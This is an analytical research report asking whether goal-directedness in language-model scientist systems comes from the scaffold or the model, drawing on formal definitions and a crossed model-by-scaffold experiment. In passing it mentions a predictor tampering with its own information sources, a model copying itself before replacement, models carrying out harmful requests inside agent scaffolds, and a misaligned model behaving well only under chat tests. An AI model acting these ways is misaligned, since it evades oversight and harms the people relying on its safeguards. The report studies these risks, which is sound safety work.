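# Whether goal-directedness in language-model scientist systems comes from the scaffold or the model

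## What a language-model scientist system consists of

A language-model scientist system does research by repeatedly calling a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code or instrument commands to test it, takes in the result and tries again, often for hours with nobody watching. Researchers have built such systems for mathematics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning. Each has two parts. The *model* is the trained network, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during a run. The *scaffold* is the surrounding prompts, tool routing, memory and control code that turn the model's text into actions.

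Goal-directedness, roughly the propensity to use one's capabilities in pursuit of a given goal, might come from a system's scaffold, from its model, or from both. Suppose a system runs an experiment that fails, then runs thirty-nine variations of it. Most people who read the log would say that the system wants the result. A few lines of control code in the scaffold may have called the model forty times with a fresh prompt each time, so that no single call involved more than one attempt. Or the code may have only passed results back, while the model, free to stop after any failure, responded to each one with another experiment. The logs could look alike in both cases, so one has to know what each part of the system does before asking where its goal-directedness comes from.

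### One cycle of a search

The division of labour is easiest to see in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It keeps a population of programs and improves them by variation and selection. The user states the goal through a few artifacts, which according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) include a problem statement in plain language and a first, usually naive, program. There is also a *scorer*, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as a deterministic piece of code that runs a program and assigns it a number. One cycle then goes as follows, in the account that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives of the design:

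1. Code draws earlier programs from a database and builds a prompt. The prompt contains a description of the task, the parent program to improve, the scores so far and the rules for writing an edit.
2. The model answers with some reasoning and one or more edits, each consisting of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
3. Code extracts the edits and applies them, which yields a child program.
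4. The scorer runs the child and returns its score.
5. Code stores the child, ranks the database by score or diversity, deletes some programs if the database is full, and goes back to the first step.

Only the second step involves the model. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a similar system in which the code fills each prompt with some top-scoring programs and some drawn at random from the rest, so the scaffold also sets the balance between refining a good idea and looking elsewhere. The model does not choose which parent program it gets. It gets feedback on its last proposal only if the code includes that proposal in a later prompt, and it cannot stop the search. The loop keeps calling the model until it reaches its end, even if forty children in a row fail to beat their parent.

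The model's contribution can be called goal-like in one respect: to propose edits that tend to raise the score, it has to pick up the aim from the prompt and write towards it. The same loop would be nearly useless with a generator of random edits. The model does not contribute persistence here, or the content of the goal, which comes from people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows specialists who spent months finding out which constraints and scoring would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

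### The policy split

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, write the division down as a formula. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. Their scientific agent has one overall policy, $\pi$, composed of two others, $\pi_M$ for the model and $\pi_S$ for the scaffold (the labels are shortened here):

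$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = f\big(\pi_M(a_t \mid s_t),\ \pi_S(a_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps of a run, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, which can be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer. The vertical bar means "given". The state $s_t$ is the pair $(P, h_t)$, where $P$ is the task prompt and $h_t$ is the history of the run so far, including all earlier actions, tool outputs and observations. The model's policy $\pi_M$ selects each token (a word or part of one). The scaffold's policy $\pi_S$ covers prompting strategy, tool routing, memory management and orchestration logic. The function $f$ combines the two policies.

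The formula does not specify $f$. If $f$ worked like a sum, one could ask what share of the behaviour each part supplies. Shares would make little sense if it worked more like a product, so that either part alone gave nothing. The two policies also interact through the state, because a scaffold that manages memory determines what history the model reads. Where the scaffold ends and the environment begins is a choice. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment, which also serves their scoring functions. That is reasonable when the score only grades a finished run. In AlphaEvolve, however, the score determines which programs are carried into the next prompt, so the scorer belongs to the scaffold.

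Dividing the system into a scaffold policy and a model policy only describes it. Measuring what each contributes requires holding one fixed and changing the other, which is not easy in most working systems. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that purpose-built research frameworks encode structures such as fixed experiment cycles, tree search and specialised roles. These can make the agents more reliable, but they also make it hard to tell the framework's contribution from the agent's capability.

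### The range of designs

Evolutionary programs are at one end of the range, leaving the model very few decisions because nearly all are made in code. A fixed research pipeline leaves the model more. The code sets the order of the stages, such as idea, experiment and write-up, and limits the rounds within each. It might allow four attempts to repair a crashing script and five experiments per idea. Within the experiment stage, the model plans an experiment, writes it, reads the result and plans the next. When the limit is reached, the pipeline moves on, even if another experiment looks promising.

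A looser version is Albert, which the British research funding agency ARIA built to look for made-up laws of nature in simulated worlds. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five roles that the model plays. An Explorer takes baseline measurements once. After that, a Theorist proposes hypotheses with matching experiments, a Director picks one, a Technician carries it out, and a Chronicler condenses the log when it nears the limit of what the model can read. Code fixes this order, but the Director, which is the model under a particular prompt, can end the run and submit a theory when it judges the theory complete. If the run reaches 24 hours, the program ends it and prompts the model for the best theory so far.

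The plain act-and-observe loop comes further along. The scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's tool call to the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a step limit. Ríos-García and colleagues used two such scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the programming interface parses the tool's name and arguments out of the model's output. Neither scaffold has a built-in concept of a hypothesis or an improvement. If a run continues to a fortieth experiment, it does so because the model, with thirty-nine failures in its history, produced another tool call instead of a final answer.

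In some systems, the research loop exists only as an instruction in the prompt, though the coding agent still runs on an act-and-observe loop underneath. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), on coding agents that build medical AI models for clinicians, includes such a prompt. After the line "LOOP MAX_LOOPS TIMES", the prompt lists the steps: check the state of the repository, change the training code, run it, extract the metric, keep what works and discard what doesn't. It also forbids the agent to stop before completing that many loops. The prompt in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent searches for predictive models that other AI agents can interpret, tells the agent to keep going without pausing to ask a human whether it should. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is similar. Fortune (2026) describes it as one editable file, one metric and a time limit, with plain-text instructions.

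These cases do not fit neatly into the division between scaffold and model. The loop is written in the prompt, which is part of the scaffold. But it produces forty experiments only if the model has a *trained disposition*, a tendency that training put into its weights, to keep following a long instruction after many discouraging results. One would expect different models to run the same written loop differently, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports this for two agents with identical loop files. The builders of these systems wrote "keep going" in the prompt, which suggests that they did not trust the model to continue unprompted, though it may have been only a precaution.

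### Sessions and outer loops

A *session* is one continuous stretch of model work. The *outer loop* is the part of the scaffold that starts a new attempt after each result and determines which attempts to keep. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent starts each session by reading a log of everything tried so far. It then submits exactly one experiment to a computing cluster and, as instructed, ends its turn without waiting to check on the job. Control returns to it when the job completes. Because the model stops after every experiment, the project continues from one experiment to the next through the log and the restart, which are both outside the model.

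In the same system, a scaffold rule can be mistaken for a trait of the model. After each experiment, the agent compares the result with the current best and commits or discards the change. The paper acknowledges that this rule imposes greedy hill-climbing (accepting only steps that improve on the current best) and affects which hypotheses the agent proposes next. Someone who saw only the proposals might attribute them to the model's preference for cautious research.

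Within a session, a coding agent can already work in a small loop, writing a script, running it, reading the error, correcting the script and running it again before it returns anything. *Project Auto-World* (2026) gave an evolutionary procedure and a coding agent the same task, which was to write a short function that generates problems hard for a neural network to solve. The coding agent could build up context over several experimental runs, execute code and inspect the results, so it did part of what the program's code did in the evolutionary procedure.

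In ARIA's second benchmark, models had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and each experiment had a cost. In one setup the model could also write and run programs, and writing and running one cost no more than a single experiment. The models used this to write optimisers, which are search loops that exist as code but are the model's own work. ARIA found that in some runs a long debugging or optimisation loop dominated the attempt. Removing the outer loop therefore does not remove retrying. The amount of trial and revision that the remaining session allows is a separate quantity, and it can be large.

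### Why the location matters

The best-known proposal that depends on the answer to this question is "Scientist AI", from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It aims to provide the scientific benefits of advanced AI without building agents. The system has two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that takes a question and returns the probability of an answer. It has no lasting goals and keeps no memory between queries.

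Research requires choosing experiments, which looks like a job for an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that it need not be. Their cycle starts from data, over which the system holds a probability distribution of competing theories. It then samples experiments that are likely to tell those theories apart, people perform or simulate the experiments, and the new observations go into the data set for the next round. The measure of a good experiment is its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the theories. They explain this in words; in the usual notation it is

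$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(\Theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\Theta \mid D, e, y)\big]$$

where $e$ is the experiment, $\Theta$ the unknown true theory, $D$ the data so far, $y$ a possible outcome, $H$ the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and $\mathbb{E}_y$ the average over outcomes the system thinks possible. Nobody can list all experiments, so a second network learns to generate them, with a probability that rises with the gain. Working out the gain afresh for every candidate would be expensive, so a further network learns to estimate it from synthetic cases: the system draws a candidate experiment, draws a theory it finds plausible, and then draws an outcome on the assumption that the theory is correct. The generator then trains on the estimator's output. The Scientist AI itself also screens the proposed experiments for danger.

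The Scientist AI is a research loop like the designs above, but a predictor takes the model's place, information gain is the scorer, and people carry out the step that acts on the world. It may still have preferences, since it ranks some experiments above others. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such a system might tamper with its own sources of information, and they propose to prevent this by treating its computations as external to the world it reasons about. They also acknowledge that a user could easily turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and the new observations back into the next query. This could even happen inadvertently, if external scaffolding repeatedly queries the system about what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answer.

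The loop is one route to goal-directedness, and the same paper describes another, which is further training of the model. According to the paper, a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on what people ask for and approve of) typically make it so. Even an untuned model can serve a goal if a scaffold writes the goal into each prompt. The proposal's theory therefore allows for both sources but does not specify how much each contributes in the systems people run.

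If the loop supplies the goal-directedness, a goal-free predictor may become an agent as soon as someone automates the human step, and careful training of the predictor will not prevent this. This case is still somewhat reassuring, because people can read control code, limit it and switch it off. If the model supplies the goal-directedness, it comes from weights that nobody can yet read in that way, but a predictor trained differently might stay harmless even inside a loop.

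A newer version of the proposal tries to make use of the first possibility. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate a Predictor from a Scaffold and put any agency the system needs into explicit, auditable code. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers, and a guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Under stated assumptions, they prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. This probability is at most the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss before training starts, multiplied by a factor for how far training might concentrate on them. The bound applies to the Predictor and its guarded answers. They place the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor outside the paper's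 scope, and an automated research loop would be such a scaffold.

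## What goal-directedness means here and what each answer predicts

Whether a research run counts as goal-directed can depend on the definition, so anyone asking where goal-directedness comes from must first define it. Researchers who study AI agents use three kinds of definition. One compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities. Another depends on whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Under the oldest, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps to predict its behaviour.

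### Use of capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This is also the working sense of the word here. They object to earlier measures that equated goal-directedness with task performance, because performance arguably depends more on ability. A weak system that does everything it can is fully goal-directed in their sense. A strong one that takes a single careless measurement and moves on is not. In shortened notation, their formula is

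$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{full}}(c) - J_{\text{random}}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average return of the system's policy $\pi$, where the return is the sum of the rewards it collects in a task. $J_{\text{full}}(c)$ is the return from full use of the system's relevant capabilities $c$, defined as the highest average return of any policy with those capabilities. $J_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from choosing actions at random. If random choice earns 20 points, full use of capabilities earns 80 and the system earns 65, the system's goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A value of 1 means full use of capabilities, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A value above 1 means that the estimate of the system's capabilities is wrong.

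Nobody can observe the full-use return directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from parts of the task. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks. They first record the model's errors when it only has to measure one block. Then they simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that measure tallest. Most of the models they tested built lower towers than this simulated builder, so they did worse than their own skills allow. The estimate assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. If it doesn't, bad planning would look like lack of effort.

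The measure suits a model on its own, as long as the goal is the one in the prompt. Training may also have given the model goals that can compete with the stated one, such as finishing quickly, and Everitt and colleagues did not measure those. The measure is almost uninformative for an outer loop on its own. If the loop's code always keeps the higher score, the loop gets a 1 as long as it works, because code like this can't vary how hard it tries.

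The whole system has capabilities that the model lacks. Suppose random choice scores 0.5 on average, the model's best single attempt scores 0.6, and the model inside a loop scores 0.9. With the model's capability in the denominator, the system's goal-directedness would be (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 4. It exceeds 1 because the denominator leaves out the loop's repeated attempts. But sometimes the loop is part of the model's own capability. When models in ARIA's benchmark wrote their own optimisers, they were using an available resource, which counts towards goal-directedness under the definition.

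### Response to changed effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes things that produce a good outcome by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

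Their standard example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. An experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1, gives the mouse repeated trials to notice the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing has changed. Two further conditions establish that the mouse is choosing for the sake of the cheese. It must still adapt to changes in where the cheese is likely to be when getting the cheese has no further consequences, and it must stop adapting when its choice no longer affects anything.

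Whether something counts as an agent often depends on how much of the system one includes. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Had the designers known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent but that the thermostat together with its creation process is. They treat reinforcement learning policies the same way, because a policy is frozen after training and will not generally adapt to a new environment, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy for that environment.

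A language model's weights are also frozen during a run, so by this reasoning the model alone is not an agent. But unlike a thermostat, a language model can read that an action now has different consequences. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human this in ordinary language, and one can tell a language model in the same way. If the tool outputs in its history show that heating a sample has begun to lower the yield, the model may choose a lower temperature next. This changes the rule for choosing the next experiment from the current situation, even though the weights stay the same. The definition specifies what to look for, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does this.

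A whole system can pass the test even when nobody retrains its model. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that works out the hidden rules of a business database. The agent edits a record and looks for changes it did not make. If changing a quantity also changes a total, for example, a rule probably links the two fields. The agent stores each rule as a condition with an effect, and it can add, refine or retire rules as the database changes. The language model's weights are never updated, so all lasting adaptation is in the stored rules.

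One can also describe the same system as one agent or several. Kenton and colleagues show this with actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed diagram contains two agents, because the actor optimises the critic's rating and the critic optimises its own accuracy. A diagram that leaves out the critic contains a single agent that pursues the reward. Both diagrams are correct. One can likewise describe a model and its loop as two parts with different functions or as one system that pursues the score.

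### Dennett's intentional stance

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, quote Dennett's strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from physics or from how the thing is built. Treating a falling stone as an agent doesn't help, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "start heating below this temperature" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near this temperature". Orseau and colleagues add the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its behaviour well.

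They turn the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and considers two families of explanation. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* chooses outputs that serve some utility function, with occasional mistakes. If both families start out equally probable, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

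where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged by their prior weights, assign to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the same for devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving through a small grid. An object that headed straight for a balloon came out as an agent, and so did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. An object that ran in circles came out as a device. Random movement for 100 steps gave a probability of 0.92 for "device", although neither family predicted it well.

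MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of a probability. For a single decision $D$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$, their maximum entropy goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right]$$

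$\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever the system observes before deciding, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Each comparison policy $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ reaches a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible, and together these policies cover every level of competence. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues $\mathcal{U}$ with some competence than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Random choice scores 0, as does any system that cannot affect the utility.

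MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the adaptation test because it requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", and the same causal model can pass or fail depending on whether it has those labels. Their own measure depends on behaviour in the situations that actually occur, so it may not distinguish a true goal from something that merely correlates with it. They suggest that testing under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might fix this. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, and Everitt also led the work on use of capability, so the definitions are more like successive attempts within one research programme than the views of rival schools.

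The choice of variables matters for research systems. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when it is measured against its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model against the text it produces. The measure has to use something in the world, such as the yield of a reaction. Easy goals also give little evidence. In a small grid, the score of optimal policies fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the goal region grew from one square to two, because more policies then reached it.

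Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, offer a version that is easier to compute. They take the probability of getting the policy by solving for a random reward function and divide it by the probability of picking that policy at random. They read Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. If so, the intentional stance can fit several parts of a research system at once. The model resembles AlphaGo's network, with a huge mechanical description and a short goal description, while the loop resembles the thermostat. The stance fits the whole system as readily as it fits the model, and gives no reason to credit one over the other.

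### A loop around a generator with no aim

A simple calculation shows how far a loop can go without help from its generator. Suppose the generator produces numbers at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer returns each number as its own score. The loop asks for $n$ numbers and keeps the highest. The highest is below some value $x$ only if all $n$ numbers are, which has probability $x^n$. The expected value of the kept number is therefore

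$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A single draw averages 0.5, the highest of fifteen averages about 0.94, and the highest of forty about 0.98. If someone changes the scorer to reward small numbers, the generator works exactly as before, but the number the loop keeps from fifteen draws averages about 0.06. The system's output follows whatever the scorer rewards, even though the generator has no information about the goal and the loop's code only compares two numbers and keeps the one with the higher score.

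If goal-directedness means use of capability, the answer depends on what the whole system could have done. Random choice among the fifteen candidates would average 0.5. If the system can only draw fifteen numbers and keep one, keeping the best is the most it can do, so its goal-directedness is 1. If we count it as able to produce any number up to 1, its goal-directedness is (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.88. The generator alone does no better than chance, so it scores 0 if it could have named any number. If it can only draw at random, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined.

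The adaptation test gives a similar result, except that the loop's result depends on what counts as its input. The generator fails because its output doesn't depend on the scorer. The whole system passes if the number it keeps is treated as its decision, since a new scorer leads to a different choice. The loop alone passes if its input is the candidates and the scorer is part of the world. If its input is the scores, it fails because its rule, "keep the highest", is as fixed as a thermostat's. In either case, the loop adapts only to changes that reach the scorer. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, if the winning programs began to fail in use but the scorer's code stayed the same, the loop would keep selecting the same programs.

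The generator scores 0 on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. They define the measure for finite sets of options, but extended to a continuous range it gives the whole system a score of about $\ln(n+1) - 1$ when $n$ is large, or roughly 1.8 for fifteen draws. The calculation of Orseau and colleagues depends more on the observer. Someone who saw only the kept numbers would have good reason to suppose that the system's goal is a high score. Someone who had read the code would have a mechanical description about as long as the goal-based one, so the case would again be borderline.

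The whole system can therefore count as goal-directed under all three definitions even though the generator has no goal under any of them, so a high score after many attempts is not evidence that the model has a goal. A fair comparison for a research loop is a *one-shot null*, the best result from an equal number of independent sessions with no outer loop. Only improvement beyond that result can come from learning between attempts. Selection can also only choose among the candidates the generator produces. If good candidates had a probability of one in a billion, fifteen draws would almost never contain one, so a real model has to make them far more probable.

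### Three hypotheses and their predictions

On the *loop hypothesis*, the outer loop supplies the persistence and the selection, and the model supplies candidates. Any model of similar ability would do. On the *model hypothesis*, training has given the model tendencies to persist, check results and revise, and the scaffold mostly passes text back and forth. The *combination hypothesis* is that both are necessary in some measure, and in its most interesting form it includes an *interaction*: the effect of a scaffold depends on which model is in it. If $G(m, s)$ is the measured goal-directedness of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, the interaction between two models and two scaffolds is

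$$I = [G(m_2, s_2) - G(m_2, s_1)] - [G(m_1, s_2) - G(m_1, s_1)]$$

When $I$ is zero, the two contributions add up, but raw scores can produce a false interaction. For example, a better generator that also has no aim might produce numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Keeping the best of fifteen raises its average from 0.75 to about 0.97, a gain of 0.22, whereas the original generator gained 0.44. The better generator gained less because it had less room to improve, not because the loop suits it less. The formula of Everitt and colleagues removes this difference. With random choice among each generator's own candidates as the baseline and 1 as the ceiling, both systems get about 0.88.

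We derived the table below from the three hypotheses, and none of the works named here contains it. It states each hypothesis in its pure form, with everything else held equal.

| Change to the system | If the loop is the source | If the model is the source | If they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the model, keep the scaffold | Persistence stays the same; only the quality of candidates changes | Persistence and use of results change in every scaffold | The change is large in some scaffolds and small in others |
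| Remove the outer loop, leave one long session | Retrying ends with the first answer | Retrying continues inside the session | Retrying continues with some models only |
| Forbid the model to stop | Results improve with any model, as they would with more rounds of a loop | A model that would have stopped gains little and fills the time with repetition | Results improve only with models that learn from what they read |
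| Scramble the results that the model reads, while the loop selects on true scores | Progress hardly changes | Progress falls to the level of the one-shot null | Progress falls by an amount that depends on both the model and the scaffold |
| Retrain the model to persist or check more | Little changes apart from the candidates | The new behaviour appears in every scaffold | The new behaviour appears only where the scaffold leaves the model that decision |
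| Give the prompt and the scorer conflicting goals | The kept results follow the scorer | The proposals and the final result follow the prompt | The proposals follow the prompt, and the loop keeps those that best suit the scorer |

In the row on scrambled results, it matters which part of the system receives the false scores. In the random-generator example, sending false scores to the generator changes nothing, but sending them to the loop brings the average back down to 0.5. Scrambling the scores sent to both at once would show that the system needs feedback, but not which part uses it.

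Conflicting goals are possible because the goal enters most systems in two places, the choice of actions and the measure of success. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on automated research in cosmology, writes the choice of action as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the high-level goal, $\mathcal{T}$ the available tools and $\mathcal{C}_{t-1}$ the context so far. It defines success separately, as the expected utility of the whole sequence of actions and observations. The formalism doesn't require the two to agree. Suppose the prompt asks for small numbers, the model proposes numbers between 0 and 0.2, and the scorer rewards large ones. The best of fifteen proposals then averages about 0.19, which is near the top of that range but still small. This result could be read as obedience to either goal, so an experimenter has to look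 at all the proposals as well as the winner. It also matters whether the model sees the scores, since it can learn from them what the scorer rewards.

Removing the loop does not stop the model from retrying within a session, and it also reduces computing time unless the experimenter gives the single session as much as the loop had. If the experimenter swaps models instead, a stronger model may continue because it still has good ideas while a weaker one has run out, which is a difference in capability. Everitt and colleagues include a capability term in their definition for this reason, but few research tasks divide into parts as neatly as stacking blocks does.

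### Tests of a model outside its scaffold

It would be much easier to test the model alone and infer how it will behave inside a research system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this inference is not yet justified. They criticise the common safety tests in which a model is given a description of a situation and asked what it would do. Such tests rely on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call Scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers generalise to its behaviour in real situations with a scaffold around it.

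They name four differences that the assumption has to survive:

- The inputs differ. A questionnaire might tell a model that a replacement is due tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would find that fact in one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy.
- The outputs differ, because an agent builds long actions out of small tool calls instead of choosing from a few written options.
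- An agent gets feedback and adjusts, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one answer.
- The scaffold changes the processing, through memory and through prompts that elicit planning.

The same differences apply to research. A model asked whether it would run a fortieth experiment after thirty-nine failures would be answering from a one-line description, but in a real run it would have the thirty-nine failed experiments, or the scaffold's summary of them, in its history.

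Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect concerns capability. In one study they cite, a simple scaffold raised success at a mathematical puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this does not show that the model became more or less inclined to use its abilities. Their evidence on refusals is more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out inside an agent scaffold, even without a jailbreak prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model on human feedback and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In both cases, a trained disposition did not carry over from chat to agentic settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open, and they do not expect their main argument to extend to tests of a model's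 internals.

The best reply comes from Everitt and colleagues, who regard goal-directedness as an intrinsic property of a model that is partly independent of the task. They found that models ranked in roughly the same order across four block-stacking tasks, and that encouragement in the prompt moved a model only part of the way to full use of its capabilities. So some dispositions do persist when circumstances change. But all four tasks used one simple environment, and they describe their models as non-scaffolded. In this report's terms, the models had a thin scaffold, since code passed each action to the environment and returned the result. The tests are therefore much closer to a research run than a questionnaire is, but still far from a system with an outer loop and a memory.

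The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates a model's level of persistence from its ranking against other models. A scaffold might make every model more persistent by the same amount. Testing the models without the scaffold would then underestimate their persistence in it, but still correctly predict which of two models persists longer. If the scaffold also changes the ranking, the test would get the ranking wrong too, and that change is itself an interaction between scaffold and model. To find out which happens, researchers have to run several models in several scaffolds.

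## Experiments that swap the model or the scaffold

In a crossed experiment, every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks, so an experimenter can see the effect of changing only the model or only the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues did this for scientific work, with more than 25,000 runs. They conclude that the model determines both how well an agent performs and how it reasons, and that the scaffold contributes little. Several other comparisons suggest the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds the researchers compared and how they divided credit between the two.

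### Three models in two scaffolds

The eight domains differ in how much the agent must find out for itself. Four call for a known kind of procedure: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst surface, training a predictor of material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent must form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a hidden resistor network. The eighth is retrosynthesis, in which the agent plans a route from purchasable chemicals to a target molecule. Most domains come in several *scopes*, from narrow and guided to open-ended.

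The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each ran in both of the act-and-observe scaffolds described earlier, ReAct and structured tool calling, with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

The analysis has two stages. The first measures ability outside the agent tasks. For each domain, experts wrote between 20 and 106 questions about facts and between 20 and 29 about reasoning, and all three models answered them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, converts the answers into ability scores:

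$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly. Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated ability separately for knowledge ($\theta_K$) and reasoning ($\theta_R$).

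The second stage uses these scores to predict the probability $p$ of success in the agent tasks. In shortened notation,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \lambda_{e\ell}\,\theta_K + \psi_{e\ell}\,\theta_R + \gamma_s + \alpha_{e\ell} + \dots$$

where $e$ is the environment (the simulated or real laboratory of one domain), $\ell$ the scope and $s$ the scaffold. The weights $\lambda$ and $\psi$ can differ between environments and scopes. The terms left out cover the individual task, the length of the tool descriptions, and whether the score is for a whole task or a part of one. The researchers fitted eight versions of this equation and kept the one that best predicted data it had not seen.

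Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that the equation explains, environment and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. In the raw scores, too, the gap between models was larger than the gap between scaffolds in nearly all environments.

### What the 41.4% measures

The 41.4% that the abstract credits to the model is the share for the reasoning-ability score, which has a separate value for each of the 24 pairs of model and domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered 95% of the reasoning questions on molecular simulation correctly but only 31% of those on spectra, so some of the 41.4% may reflect differences between domains. The appendix adds the share for knowledge ability and labels the 45.2% total "model identity", but that total has the same problem.

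None of the eight versions includes a term for the interaction between model and scaffold. The scores suggest that one was needed. On the catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00 in ReAct and 1.00 in tool calling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 in both. Averaging the published task scores over all 17 combinations of environment and scope, with equal weight, gives this:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
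|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o does better than GPT-OSS-120B in one scaffold and worse in the other. About 77% of the variance in these six averages comes from the model, 5% from the scaffold and 18% from the interaction between the two. The model still matters most by a wide margin, but most of the scaffold's effect depends on which model it is used with.

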